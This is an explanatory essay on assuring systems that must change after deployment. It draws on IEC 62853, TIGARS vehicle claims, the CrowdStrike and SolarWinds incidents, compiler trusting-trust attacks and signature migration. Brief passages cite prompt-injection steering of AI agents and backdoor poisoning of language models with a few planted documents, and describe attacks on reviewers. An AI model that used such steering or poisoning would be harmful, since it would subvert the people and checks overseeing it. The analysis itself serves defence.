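If a heater exceeds its agreed limit, its file enters the failure response cycle. Staff first restore the service, perhaps at reduced power, then explain the failure and provide any compensation due. The file then splits into two copies. One returns to operation so that the heater can keep running, and the other goes to the consensus stage with a report of the problem. If the parties agree on a permanent repair, the repaired version later replaces the one in service. If they decide that no repair is needed, the existing version stays.

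This arrangement partly solves the problem of waiting for approval during an attack, because staff can contain the attack first and negotiate the permanent repair afterwards. However, someone has to agree on the emergency measures in advance, and an attacker may be content to force the system to run at reduced power for several months.

Both cycles begin only when someone recognises that a failure or change has happened. Kinoshita and colleagues want engineers to define as many kinds of failure, change and normal behaviour as they can, with an automatic test for each. Data that match none of the definitions count as unexpected, and a person must judge what they mean and take responsibility for that judgement. If the data show a failure or a change, staff add a new definition so that the system will detect it next time.

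Operators can also treat data as unexpected when the automatic test has classed them as normal but something about them looks wrong. Kinoshita and colleagues include this rule because they assume the list of known failures will always have gaps. The rule helps against an attacker who has learned to keep every reading within its normal range, but it depends on an operator having enough time and experience to become suspicious.

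### Going back to earlier decisions

A company may detect a change and still fail to act on it, because reopening old decisions is slow and unpopular. Kinoshita and colleagues see this as a weakness of the traditional waterfall method, in which each stage of development is supposed to finish before the next begins. Because returning to an earlier stage is expensive, staff may postpone a necessary change, act as if it were unnecessary, or make it outside the official procedure.

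In their model, returning to earlier work is normal. The model divides a project into phases, from planning through design and trials to live operation, and all the stages of the double cycle take place within each phase. Every phase has a named person in charge, so a developer who finds a mistake in the original plan knows who can approve a correction, even if the planning team has broken up. The company must also keep each phase's records when staff leave or a partner withdraws.

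The worked example is an imagined service that shares electricity among at least three microgrids, which are small local networks of generators and consumers. One company provides the service, another designs the software, a third operates it, and a fourth runs the main distribution network. The service provider needs contracts that require the other three to tell it promptly about failures and changes. Without such contracts, even a well-run company could miss a threat that its supplier already knew about.

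The example also raises a question about what consensus means, because customers of the microgrid service can comment at the accountability stage but take no direct part in the consensus or development stages. For the heater, this would mean nurseries heard about the new temperature limit only after others had chosen it.

### Tokens that carry evidence

Some of the same researchers had already expressed the double cycle as a Petri net, a mathematical model of processes that can run at the same time. A Petri net has places, tokens that sit in them, and transitions that move tokens between places. In the life cycle model, a place is a point where a version waits for a decision, and a transition is a stage of work.

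A token in a simple Petri net is only a marker. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that in this model it contains both an artefact, such as a specification or program, and the evidence that the artefact meets the condition for being in that place. If *C*<sub>P</sub> is the condition for place *P*, a token there is a pair

$$(a, e), \quad \text{where } e \text{ is evidence for } C_P(a)$$

To move on to place *Q*, people have to turn this into a new pair (*a*′, *e*′), where *e*′ is evidence for *C*<sub>Q</sub>(*a*′). For the nursery heater, the places before and after development could hold these tokens:

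| Place | Artefact | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for development | Request for a 45 °C limit | The parties have approved the request | Signed approval |
| Ready for accountability | New controller | The controller keeps the water at 45 °C or below | Test results |

A controller without test results is not a valid token for the second place, so it cannot move forward. The researchers borrowed this method from a branch of logic that treats a statement as a type of data and its proofs as items of that type. A computer can then check that a proof matches a statement, much as it checks that a date field contains a date.

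Because the evidence comes with each version, software can assemble an up-to-date assurance argument whenever someone asks for one. The software could also stop a company from releasing an update on a promise to finish the tests later. But the evidence may include expert judgements and signed approvals, and software can confirm that the right person signed but not that their judgement was correct. Bloomfield and colleagues say the main purpose is to make the rules for decisions explicit enough for everyone to examine and agree on, not to automate the decisions.

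In 2020 the mathematical model existed, but guidance on the evidence needed at each stage was still being planned, and so was a shared platform where manufacturers could use the model and exchange assurance information.

### Claims about a vehicle's future

The TIGARS project used the life cycle model to fill in the part of a vehicle's assurance case that concerns its future. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the claim that a vehicle will remain trustworthy into three smaller ones:

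- The changes that people agree on are adequate.
- The developers actually make those changes.
- Someone detects the need for change, and the arrangements for deciding what to do and accounting for it are adequate.

Suppose people start putting stickers on stop signs that make a vehicle's camera system misread them. The developers would need evidence that they would hear about the misread signs, choose an effective response (such as retraining the system on altered signs), and get the new version to every vehicle. They would also have to account for changes to the training data and learning tools, and show how they would validate the retrained system.

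These claims are more specific than a promise to keep the vehicle safe, and an assessor could ask for evidence for each. Bloomfield and colleagues did not supply that evidence. They say the most detailed claims need further research, particularly for components that use machine learning. They also say the argument must allow for attacks on the change process and for changes to the process itself.

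### The delivery service study

The project did apply one part of IEC 62853 in detail, to an imagined parcel service. A customer puts a parcel in a driverless vehicle and requests delivery by phone. The vehicle drives to the recipient, who unloads the parcel. If the vehicle breaks down on the way, the operator tries to restart it and, if that fails, sends another.

The researchers began with ten short specifications for this service and a diagram showing each function, what it needed from the others and which organisation was responsible for it. They rewrote the outcomes that the standard requires of failure response as requirements for parcel delivery. For example, the outcome that a failure's immediate harms should be mitigated became a requirement to resume an interrupted delivery or compensate the user.

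They then checked whether the specifications met each requirement. If a requirement went unmet without a good reason, they revised it or the specifications and checked again. By the end, they had added more than 20 specifications.

Some requirements were still not fully met:

- Identifying the key functions and setting goals for protecting them needed a more detailed hazard analysis, because the researchers had only brainstormed the hazards.
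- Deciding how to treat particular faults needed further analysis of the vehicle as well as the service.
- Showing that the failure response was flexible enough would require evidence from the whole life cycle, especially from operation.
- Showing that the public continued to trust the service would also require evidence from operation.
- Giving people the information they needed depended partly on the accountability and change accommodation views, which the study did not examine in depth.

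The gap in identifying key functions is important because the standard's method for dealing with unforeseen causes starts with that step. The missing evidence from operation is less surprising, since design work cannot show how staff will behave in an emergency that has not happened yet.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider the method effective because it improved the specifications. It clearly helped them find omissions, but the original specifications were brief, and the study did not test whether an ordinary hazard analysis would have found the same ones. The study also covered only the failure response view and left change accommodation for future work. It therefore gives some support for using the standard to plan for breakdowns, but almost none for the claim that a service designed this way will adapt well to new threats.

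The method may also take a lot of work. Bloomfield and colleagues call the number of detailed requirements behind the standard enormous. They expect the standard to be fairly easy to apply to systems whose developers already follow the general life cycle standard on which it is based, but not yet in the car industry. They advise starting with one level, such as the service as a whole, or one technology, such as machine learning.

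### Rules for vehicles on the road

Car manufacturers already have to meet similar legal requirements. UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and No. 156 covers software updates. Both came into force in January 2021. The EU has applied them to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Under Regulation 155, a government approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer must show that it can identify and reduce risks during development, production and the years after sale. It must monitor attacks and vulnerabilities, check whether its protections still work against new threats, and respond within a reasonable time, which the regulation does not define in days or months.

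A certificate for the management system lasts up to three years, and the authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still meets the requirements. The manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year on the results of its monitoring, including any new attacks. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

Regulation 156 requires a similar certificate, also valid for up to three years, for how the manufacturer manages software updates. The manufacturer must track the software versions in its vehicles, protect updates from tampering, and work out whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update. Vehicles that receive updates over the air must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an update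 fails.

These rules cover less than IEC 62853. They do not require manufacturers to reach a consensus with drivers or other road users, or to arrange compensation in advance. They do require more direct evidence in one respect, because the authority also has to approve each type of vehicle. Under Regulation 155, this approval includes testing a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, with a focus on the highest risks.

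The rules have affected which cars manufacturers sell. Porsche withdrew the petrol version of its Macan from the EU market in 2024 because the car did not meet the cybersecurity requirements and would have cost too much to adapt. This shows that the rules can keep older designs off the market, but not that the approved cars resist attacks better.

There is little public evidence on that question. Regulation 155 does not require manufacturers to publish their annual reports, so outsiders cannot easily compare how quickly certified companies discover and fix vulnerabilities. A useful evaluation would compare how long the same kinds of vulnerability left vehicles exposed before and after certification. Counting reported attacks would not be enough, since better monitoring could raise the number.

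### Whether a good process shows a safe product

Critics of the life-cycle view object that a company can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous system. The designers of the Airbus A300's display software could have discussed their assumption about roll rates, agreed on it, tested the software against it and explained it to the airline. The pilots would still have lost their displays, because the assumption was wrong and everyone would have shared it.

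The DEOS researchers anticipated part of this objection. *Toward an Open Systems Dependability Evaluation Framework*, a chapter in a book on the project's approach, proposes evaluating both the life cycle and what it produces. A process argument might show that a company's tests generate trustworthy evidence, and a product argument would then use that evidence to show that the remaining risks are acceptably low. Evaluators should check whether the assurance case is sound in the real world as well as consistent. The Petri net can include the same requirement by blocking the release of any version until there is evidence about that version.

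This is a good answer for a version that already exists, because people can test it. It does not settle the matter for a version that the company will build in five years to resist an attack nobody has invented yet. Defenders can reply that, before deployment, evidence about the process is the only kind available for that version. This is largely true unless a monitor or a mathematical proof limits what every future version can do, but the evidence may still be too weak.

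A good record provides some support, though less than it may seem to. Suppose a manufacturer has handled 30 changes in a row successfully. A process that mishandled one change in ten would have about a 4 per cent chance of doing this:

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

The record is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is below one in ten. If the rate were one in ten, however, the chance of mishandling at least one of the next 20 changes would be

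$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Even this calculation assumes that future changes will be about as difficult as past ones. An attacker may look for a change the company is unusually bad at handling, such as one involving a supplier who is slow to answer.

Arrangements for accountability do not fill this gap either. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that remedies for failures are a major part of what makes a vehicle acceptable, because assurance about the future cannot be perfect. A promise of compensation may make it fairer to put the vehicle on the road, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful, but it does not show that a crash is unlikely.

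Evidence about a process is more useful for finding companies that are not ready than for confirming that a company is. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly say that an organisation's competence, commitment and resources do not guarantee a trustworthy system, but that lacking them is a cause for concern. If a manufacturer has no way to receive reports of vulnerabilities, or cannot update its vehicles after sale, an assessor can reasonably conclude that it will handle new threats badly. If it can do both, the assessor still needs to know how well these processes work under attack.

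## Whether the change-handling process must itself be assured

A fault in the update process can make a safe heater dangerous. Suppose engineers have shown that one controller is safe with a 4 kW heating element and another with a 6 kW element. If the updater misreads a model number and installs the wrong controller, the water may overheat. Each controller works as its safety case describes, but neither case covers the updater.

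The seventh of the ten requirements set by Weyns and colleagues calls for assurance of the tools, people and processes behind the evidence. Their example is a model checker, which would need certification for use at run time. An engineer who gets an odd result can investigate it, but at run time a heater may act on the same result within seconds.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that attackers may target the mechanism of change, and they are also concerned about the tools that produce learned components. Training data pass through a long chain of programs, often written in Python, and an error in any of them can make the finished model less accurate. In 2020 they found no formally based tools for analysing Python code without running it, so they suggested that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical software in a language that existing tools can check.

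### Mistakes that do no harm

Assuring every part of the process to the same standard would be expensive, and some parts can fail without hurting anyone. Diemert and Weber, who look for hazards only in the managed system, still want developers to classify every adaptation, including those that seem to have nothing to do with safety. What developers then have to show about the managing system depends on the type:

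| Type of adaptation | A mistake that is still safe | What developers must show about the managing system |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | Choosing any setting, however bad | It cannot interfere with the safety-critical functions |
| Type I | Choosing a slow setting from the approved list | It applies only listed settings and switches between them safely |
| Type II | Choosing a slow setting whose conditions hold | The same, and it confirms each setting's conditions and copes if they stop holding |
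| Type III | Rejecting a good new setting | It judges new settings by a suitable method, installs only those that pass, does so safely, and responds to warning signs |

Even a list of pre-approved settings leaves two things to assure. Suppose a heater stores ten sets of gains, numbered 1 to 10, and a corrupted message specifies number 11. A program that doesn't check the number might read whatever came next in memory and use that as the gains. A few lines of code that reject any number outside the list would prevent this, and developers can test those lines thoroughly. The learning software that picks a number needs much less assurance.

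This is a good argument for assuring some parts of the process lightly, but it covers only the managing system inside the heater. The manufacturer's update server may be able to replace the list, the code that checks it, or the safety monitor. The assurance each part of the process needs therefore depends on what it can alter.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The security company CrowdStrike had two ways of changing its Falcon software, and it checked one much less thoroughly than the other. Falcon includes a sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

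New versions of the sensor contained new code. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent "rapid response content", which specified the patterns for the existing code to look for, so the company could respond to new attacks without changing the code. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates every day.

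CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes how the checks differed at the time:

| Safeguard | New sensor version | Rapid response content |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Automated and manual tests, including stress tests | A stress test for each new type of content, then an automatic validator for each update |
| Microsoft certification | Every version, along with the content current at the time | No new certification for later content |
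| Release | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then everyone | All customers at once |
| Customer's choice | Could stay one or two versions behind | No comparable control |

The rationale for the lighter checks was similar to that for Type I adaptation. The content was data, and the code that read it had already passed the full set of tests. Engineers could only fill in fields that the code defined in advance. But this argument depended on someone ensuring that every update stayed within what the code could handle.

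CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the company's process for handling changes failed. In February 2024, the company added a new type of content to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. None of the 12 automated test cases revealed the mismatch, because each had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor did not need to read the missing one. The first updates of this type also used a wildcard there and worked normally.

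At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update that required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator compared the update with the definition, which also had 21 fields, and passed it. The sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, accessed memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, so staff at first had to repair them by hand. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July.

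### What the outage cost and what changed

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres lost their systems.

Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted one in four of the largest US companies. The $5.4 billion estimate, from the insurance firm Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), covers direct losses to those companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of these losses.

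Criminals also exploited the repair work. CrowdStrike found them distributing malicious software disguised as a recovery manual and as Falcon updates. The emergency response gave them another way to attack because people who urgently needed a fix had good reason to follow unfamiliar instructions.

The company had released the update partly because earlier ones had worked and it trusted the validator. Meyers said the validator had been in use for over a decade. Ten updates a day for ten years would come to

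$$10 \times 365 \times 10 = 36{,}500$$

A record like that is strong evidence that harmful updates are rare, but it gives little indication of how much damage one could do. Because each update went to everyone at once, the first serious failure could affect every Windows customer whose computer was online.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of a list before reading from it. The company now tests each field with specific values as well as wildcards, and tests every new update before release. Updates now go to larger and larger groups of computers in turn, and customers can delay or refuse them. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code. Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company now treats content updates as code, a practice he did not believe was standard in the industry.

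Gradual release could have greatly reduced the harm. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. At the same hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that Symantec had adopted gradual releases and automatic rollback after a similar failure in 2007. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) now requires partner security companies to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

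Meyers warned, however, that customers who postpone updates go without the latest information about threats. Limiting the damage a faulty update can do makes it less risky to install updates promptly. Anscombe, quoted by CIO Dive, thought the outage would probably have been much less severe if Falcon had been running outside the kernel. Microsoft has been developing ways for security products to run outside the kernel. Meyers defended kernel access because it helps security software see what is happening on a computer and stop attackers from disabling the software.

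### SolarWinds and the trusted update

Gradual release would have done much less against the attackers who compromised SolarWinds, which makes the network management software Orion. The security company FireEye found the attack in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers had entered SolarWinds' network by September 2019. In January 2021, CrowdStrike, which was helping with the investigation, published an account of how the attackers got their code into Orion. They had planted a program on the machines that built Orion from its source code. When a build began, the program replaced a source file with an altered copy, and afterwards restored the original. It first checked that the original was the version it expected, because a mismatch could have caused an error that developers would notice.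 Anyone who inspected the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished update. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Both were true of the infected update, so the signature gave customers no reason to reject it. Their safety also depended on the program matching the source code that SolarWinds' developers had written and reviewed, and they had no evidence that it did.

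Customers began receiving infected updates in March 2020. The hidden code could stay inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a company that watched each group of computers for a day before updating the next would probably have seen no problem. Customers who installed no updates between March and December would have avoided the hidden code, but they would have gone nine months without security fixes.

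SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. In February 2021, the White House said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The full cost is hard to estimate because much of the loss was stolen information. SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

SolarWinds later redesigned its build process to produce each release in separate environments and compare the results. If an attacker altered a source file in one environment, its output would differ from the others. To avoid a mismatch, the attacker would have to compromise every environment in the same way or change the source code before it reached any of them. A US executive order in May 2021 called for stronger security in the development and build systems of companies that supply software to the government.

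### Systems that learn from live traffic

If a system learns from live traffic, an attacker may not need to enter the manufacturer's network, because anyone who can send the system data can supply some of its training material. Dykstra similarly argues that outsiders can steer AI agents through the documents and instructions the agents read. He thinks this takes fewer resources than manipulating a human colleague and is less familiar to defenders.

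For example, a heater could learn the usual temperature of its water supply by updating an average *m* after each reading *x*:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,x$$

Suppose a check rejects any reading more than 3 °C from the average. An attacker who always reports a temperature 2 °C below the current average passes the check, and each reading lowers the average by 0.2 °C. After 51 readings, the average has fallen from 12 °C to 1.8 °C. The managing system might then install the aggressive gains meant for water below 2 °C, although the real supply is still 12 °C.

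The updater, the signatures and the approved list of settings could all be working correctly. The developers could limit the damage by comparing the average with a fixed starting value as well as with the latest reading, much as the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version of a device with the original. But a tight limit would also stop the heater from adapting to a real winter, so the developers would need a second source of evidence, such as a thermometer the attacker couldn't reach.

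Researchers have shown that gradual poisoning can work against systems that learn to detect unusual network traffic. In more recent experiments on language models, a small number of planted documents could create hidden behaviour, and larger models did not necessarily need more of them. These experiments show that a small share of bad data can matter, but they mostly concern data collected before deployment, so they do not establish how often attackers succeed against systems that learn while in use.

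### Who checks the checker

CrowdStrike's validator was supposed to catch bad updates, but it was itself faulty. A second program could check the validator, but that program might have faults too. Read literally, Requirement 7 calls for only one further level of evidence, about whatever carries out the first six requirements. But producing that evidence takes more tools and people, and an assessor can ask why anyone should trust them.

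Dykstra connects the problem to a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, published in 1984. Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, with two hidden functions. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both functions to the copy. Thompson could then remove them from the compiler's source code, and the existing compiler would still add them to the next copy. Someone could read all the source code and recompile everything without finding or removing the flaw.

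Developers cannot keep adding checkers forever, so they have to decide where to stop and what to leave on trust.

### A small verified core

The chain of assurance can end at a program small enough for engineers to prove correct. The operating system kernel seL4, for instance, has fewer than 10,000 lines of C code, and its developers produced a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. A heater could have an even smaller core that accepts an update only if its signature is valid and its gains lie within approved limits. The core would then block unsafe gains even if the selection software and the manufacturer's servers went badly wrong.

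The check that CrowdStrike added to its sensor works in a similar way, though it is not a formally verified core. It stops the sensor from reading past the end of a list, whether the bad content came from an engineer's mistake, a faulty validator or an attacker.

A proof still depends on the specification, the hardware and the tool that checked the proof. A core that verified signatures perfectly would have accepted the infected Orion update, because SolarWinds had signed it. The heater's core would also accept gains within the approved limits even if someone had set those limits wrongly. The proof does not cover a replacement core, so anyone who can install one needs separate scrutiny.

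### Independent and diverse checks

If engineers cannot prove that one tool is sound, they can compare it with a different one. David A. Wheeler developed a test of this kind for Thompson's attack. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Use a second, unrelated compiler to compile the source code of the suspect one.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

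If the suspect compiler was built from that source code and the build process always gives the same output for the same input, the two should be identical. A hidden function in the suspect compiler would make them differ, unless the second compiler contained a matching one. The test shows only that the compiler corresponds to the source code, not that the source code is free of faults.

The benefit of a second check depends on how different its weaknesses are. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 updates are dangerous and a validator catches 90 per cent of them, so 1 gets through. A second check that independently catches 90 per cent would reduce this to 0.1. But if half the faults that the validator misses are also invisible to the second check, the expected number is

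$$1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.55$$

which is more than five times as many. CrowdStrike had several layers of checks, but the validator relied on the wrong number of fields and the tests used wildcards that hid the error. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume that failures are independent and to use experimental data where possible. They also warn that diversity can make a system more complex and give attackers more to attack. An attacker can also look for an update that passes every check.

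### Accountable people

The remaining option is to hold particular people responsible for whatever the tools cannot establish. Dykstra argues that organisations already have ways of doing this for human decisions. Someone who approves a change can face questions or penalties, and may say when they are unsure. When an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. Current AI systems can also sound just as confident when they lack good grounds as when they have them.

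Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand such systems and sets six conditions for making partial understanding accountable:

- People state the scope of what they understand and the assumptions behind it.
- Others can inspect the evidence.
- Someone is responsible.
- The remaining unknowns are visible.
- People can act on what they know, for example by stopping a change.
- Someone keeps all of this up to date.

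CrowdStrike could have recorded that it had tested the 21st field only with wildcards. If a named engineer had owned that record, and the release system had blocked any update that used the field differently, someone would have had to run the missing test before the 19 July update went out. This would have worked only if somebody had noticed the gap.

Dykstra also suggests measuring whether such arrangements work, including how closely claims are linked to evidence and how long it takes to withdraw a claim when its assumptions fail. These measurements could help an assessor tell whether the people named as overseers actually provide oversight. But an attacker could target the reviewers, either by sending a security team hundreds of harmless alerts so that it approves the next change without reading it properly, or by tampering with the summary the team relies on.

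The supplier responsible for a failure may also compensate customers for only a small part of the damage. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* quotes a CNN report that CrowdStrike would give customers about $60 million in credits. That is about 1 per cent of the losses Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 alone.

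## Whether the change-handling process may itself change

In the TIGARS report on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that change accommodation, as IEC 62853 describes it, should itself be able to change in response to new threats. CrowdStrike did something like this after its 2024 outage, when it corrected its software and also changed how it tests and releases updates. Companies have a further reason to do this, because an attacker who learns how a company handles changes can plan around it.

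Bloomfield and colleagues expect the whole approach to be "applied recursively", so that a company also uses its procedure for handling change to change the procedure itself. Suppose a manufacturer of water heaters learns about faults through a web form, and attackers flood the form with false reports so that staff miss the real ones. The manufacturer can then change the form through the same stages it would use for a new heater controller. Someone detects the flood, the people concerned agree on a remedy, engineers build a form that asks for the heater's serial number, and the manufacturer explains the new form to customers before putting it into service.

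When the TIGARS researchers combined IEC 62853 with security guidance for connected vehicles, they found that other parts of the standard needed to change too. The accountability view, for example, should balance openness against security and privacy. A manufacturer that fully explained every change might tell attackers which heaters it had not yet fixed.

A company that can improve its change-handling process can also weaken it, by mistake or to save money. If a board can change the engineers' procedure, someone has to decide who can change the board's procedure, and this chain of authority has to end somewhere.

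### A fixed core, an outside authority or another level

One way to end the recursion is to keep a small core fixed for the system's whole life and let everything else change. In a heater, this could be a hard-wired temperature cut-off, or a program in read-only memory that checks the signature on each update. An attacker who took over the rest of the change-handling process still could not alter the core. But the core's designers would have to get it right for every threat the heater might meet in twenty years.

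Another option is to let only an outside authority approve changes to the process. For example, a medical device manufacturer has to ask the FDA before revising its pre-approved plan. A regulator gains nothing from letting the manufacturer cut corners, and an attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's network doesn't automatically get into the regulator's. But approval takes time, and the regulator may depend on the manufacturer for most of its information. The regulator's own rules will also need to change eventually.

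The remaining option is to repeat the same process one level up. Engineers change the heater, and a board changes the engineers' procedure by the same steps of detection, agreement, development and explanation. This can be quick, and the board can learn from experience. But the board's procedure may also need to change, so the top level will still be something that either nobody changes or someone outside can change. The extra level can still be worthwhile because the board's procedure should need changing less often than the heater, which leaves more time to examine each change.

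### Replacing the signature on updates

Update signing is a hard test for all three approaches. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 heaters that connect to the internet. Each contains the manufacturer's public key and a program that uses it to check the digital signature on every update. The signature scheme, A, relies on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Anyone who found a fast way to solve it could forge the manufacturer's signature, and the heaters would install any update that person sent.

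The manufacturer therefore wants to move to scheme B, which relies on different mathematics. It could do so in four steps:

1. While nobody can forge A, it sends an update signed with A that contains a program for checking B and a new public key.
2. Each heater installs this update and from then on rejects any update without a valid B signature.
3. Each heater also refuses to go back to an earlier version. Otherwise an attacker could send it an old, genuinely signed version that accepts A, and then forge an A signature.
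4. The manufacturer finds the heaters that have not updated and deals with them separately.

The first step depends on the old scheme, so the manufacturer has to take it before that scheme fails. Once it fails, a heater cannot distinguish the real migration update from a forged one, and an attacker could install a different key and lock the manufacturer out. If 97 per cent of the heaters update within six months, 300 are left. Some may be switched off in empty houses, and they will still rely on A when someone turns them on. The manufacturer would need to reach them through a channel that does not rely on A, such as a technician with a cable or a B key stored in each heater at the factory.

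A fixed core can make matters worse. If the program that checks A is in read-only memory, attackers cannot tamper with it, but the manufacturer cannot replace it either. The designers could instead build both schemes into the core and require two valid signatures. Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of failing during the heater's life and B a 2 per cent chance, and the two are independent. The chance that an attacker can forge an update is then

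$$\text{both signatures required: } 0.10 \times 0.02 = 0.002$$

$$\text{either signature accepted: } 1 - (0.90 \times 0.98) = 0.118$$

Requiring both reduces the risk to 1 in 500. Accepting either is riskier than relying on A alone, but a manufacturer could easily end up doing this by adding the new scheme and never removing the old one.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Governments were already planning a migration of this kind because a large quantum computer could break the most widely used signature schemes. In 2022 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told suppliers of national security systems to start with software and firmware signing, to prefer quantum-resistant schemes by 2025 and to use nothing else by 2030. It put signing first partly because equipment can stay in use for decades, and some of it contains a signature check that nobody can replace. In 2024 the US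 standards body NIST published its first three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, two of them for signatures.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so a heater manufacturer cannot tell from the announcement whether its signatures are at risk.

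The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes their statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. The findings also do not break RSA-2048, which many companies use to sign software, according to a Financial Times report described in Bloomingbit's "FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048..." (December 2026).

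Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. For the heater manufacturer, the four steps stay the same but the deadline becomes uncertain. It has to send the migration update before an attacker can forge the old signature, and it may not find out when that becomes possible.

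Replacing a scheme quickly is risky because the new one may turn out to be weaker. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone can confirm it by running the code. The attack affected no production system. But if the manufacturer had already replaced A with HAWK, it would have had to migrate again, relying on HAWK to authenticate the update. Requiring signatures from both A and HAWK for several years would have protected it.

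The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that AI had become good at breaking ciphers at about the best possible time. Many post-quantum schemes are still candidates, and rejecting a candidate takes far less work than replacing a scheme inside millions of devices.

### Updating a managing system while it runs

Research on self-adaptive systems mostly handles changes to the managing system by adding another level above it. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes a method in which this added layer lets engineers replace the managing system's models and goals without stopping it. Weyns and Iftikhar tried the method on a network of 15 battery-powered sensors that monitor buildings at KU Leuven, a university in Belgium. The sensors relay messages by radio to a central gateway, where the managing system adjusts their transmission power and routes.

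At first, the managing system's two goals were to lose fewer than 10 per cent of messages and to use as little energy as possible. In each 9.5-minute cycle, it used simulations to compare 216 configurations. During a 12-hour run on the real network, it lost an average of 4.9 per cent of messages. A network with every sensor at full power lost only 2.6 per cent, but the managing system used about 27 per cent less energy.

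Weyns and Iftikhar then added a third goal, to keep the average delay of messages below 5 per cent of the cycle time. The managing system had no way to predict delays, so it had to change too. The update worked as follows:

1. Engineers wrote the new goal, built a model for predicting delays and revised the parts of the managing system that would use it.
2. They used a model checker to test the revised version against the properties they had required of the original. One was that every planned change eventually takes effect, and another was that the managing system never gets stuck. This took 2.12 seconds on average.
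3. An operator loaded the new version, and an update manager waited until all four activities of the adaptation loop were idle.
4. The program that runs the models saved their current values and held incoming data in a queue. It then loaded the new models, copied the old values into them and restarted.

In one cycle that Weyns and Iftikhar show in detail, the updated system chose a configuration with a predicted delay of 4.8 per cent of the cycle time, compared with 14.9 per cent for the one it would have chosen without the new goal. The predicted message loss was 7.5 per cent, still within the limit. The example shows that a managing system can take on a new goal while it runs, but predictions for a single cycle give little idea of how often such updates would go wrong.

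The guarantees carry over to the new version only if the update manager and the program that runs the models both work correctly. Weyns and Iftikhar support their correctness with extensive testing. The method does not explain how to replace either component safely, so in effect both are fixed. It does not cover updates that would also alter the managed system, so it could not help with an attack that the network could resist only with new sensors.

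The update procedure has another weakness against attackers. The software does not confirm in any of the ten steps that anyone has checked the new version. A careless operator, or an attacker with the operator's password, could therefore load an unchecked version. The update manager could instead require a machine-checkable certificate, as Rushby suggests for other runtime changes.

### A learning layer above the managing system

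Engineers could add the delay goal because they knew what they wanted. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) considers changes that nobody has described yet. Some managing systems use machine learning to predict which configurations will meet their goals, so they don't have to analyse every one. The learned model sorts configurations into classes, such as "low energy use, few lost messages". If radio interference changes, configurations may start to behave in ways that fit none of these classes, and the model's predictions become unreliable. Security systems have a similar problem when a new kind of intrusion appears.

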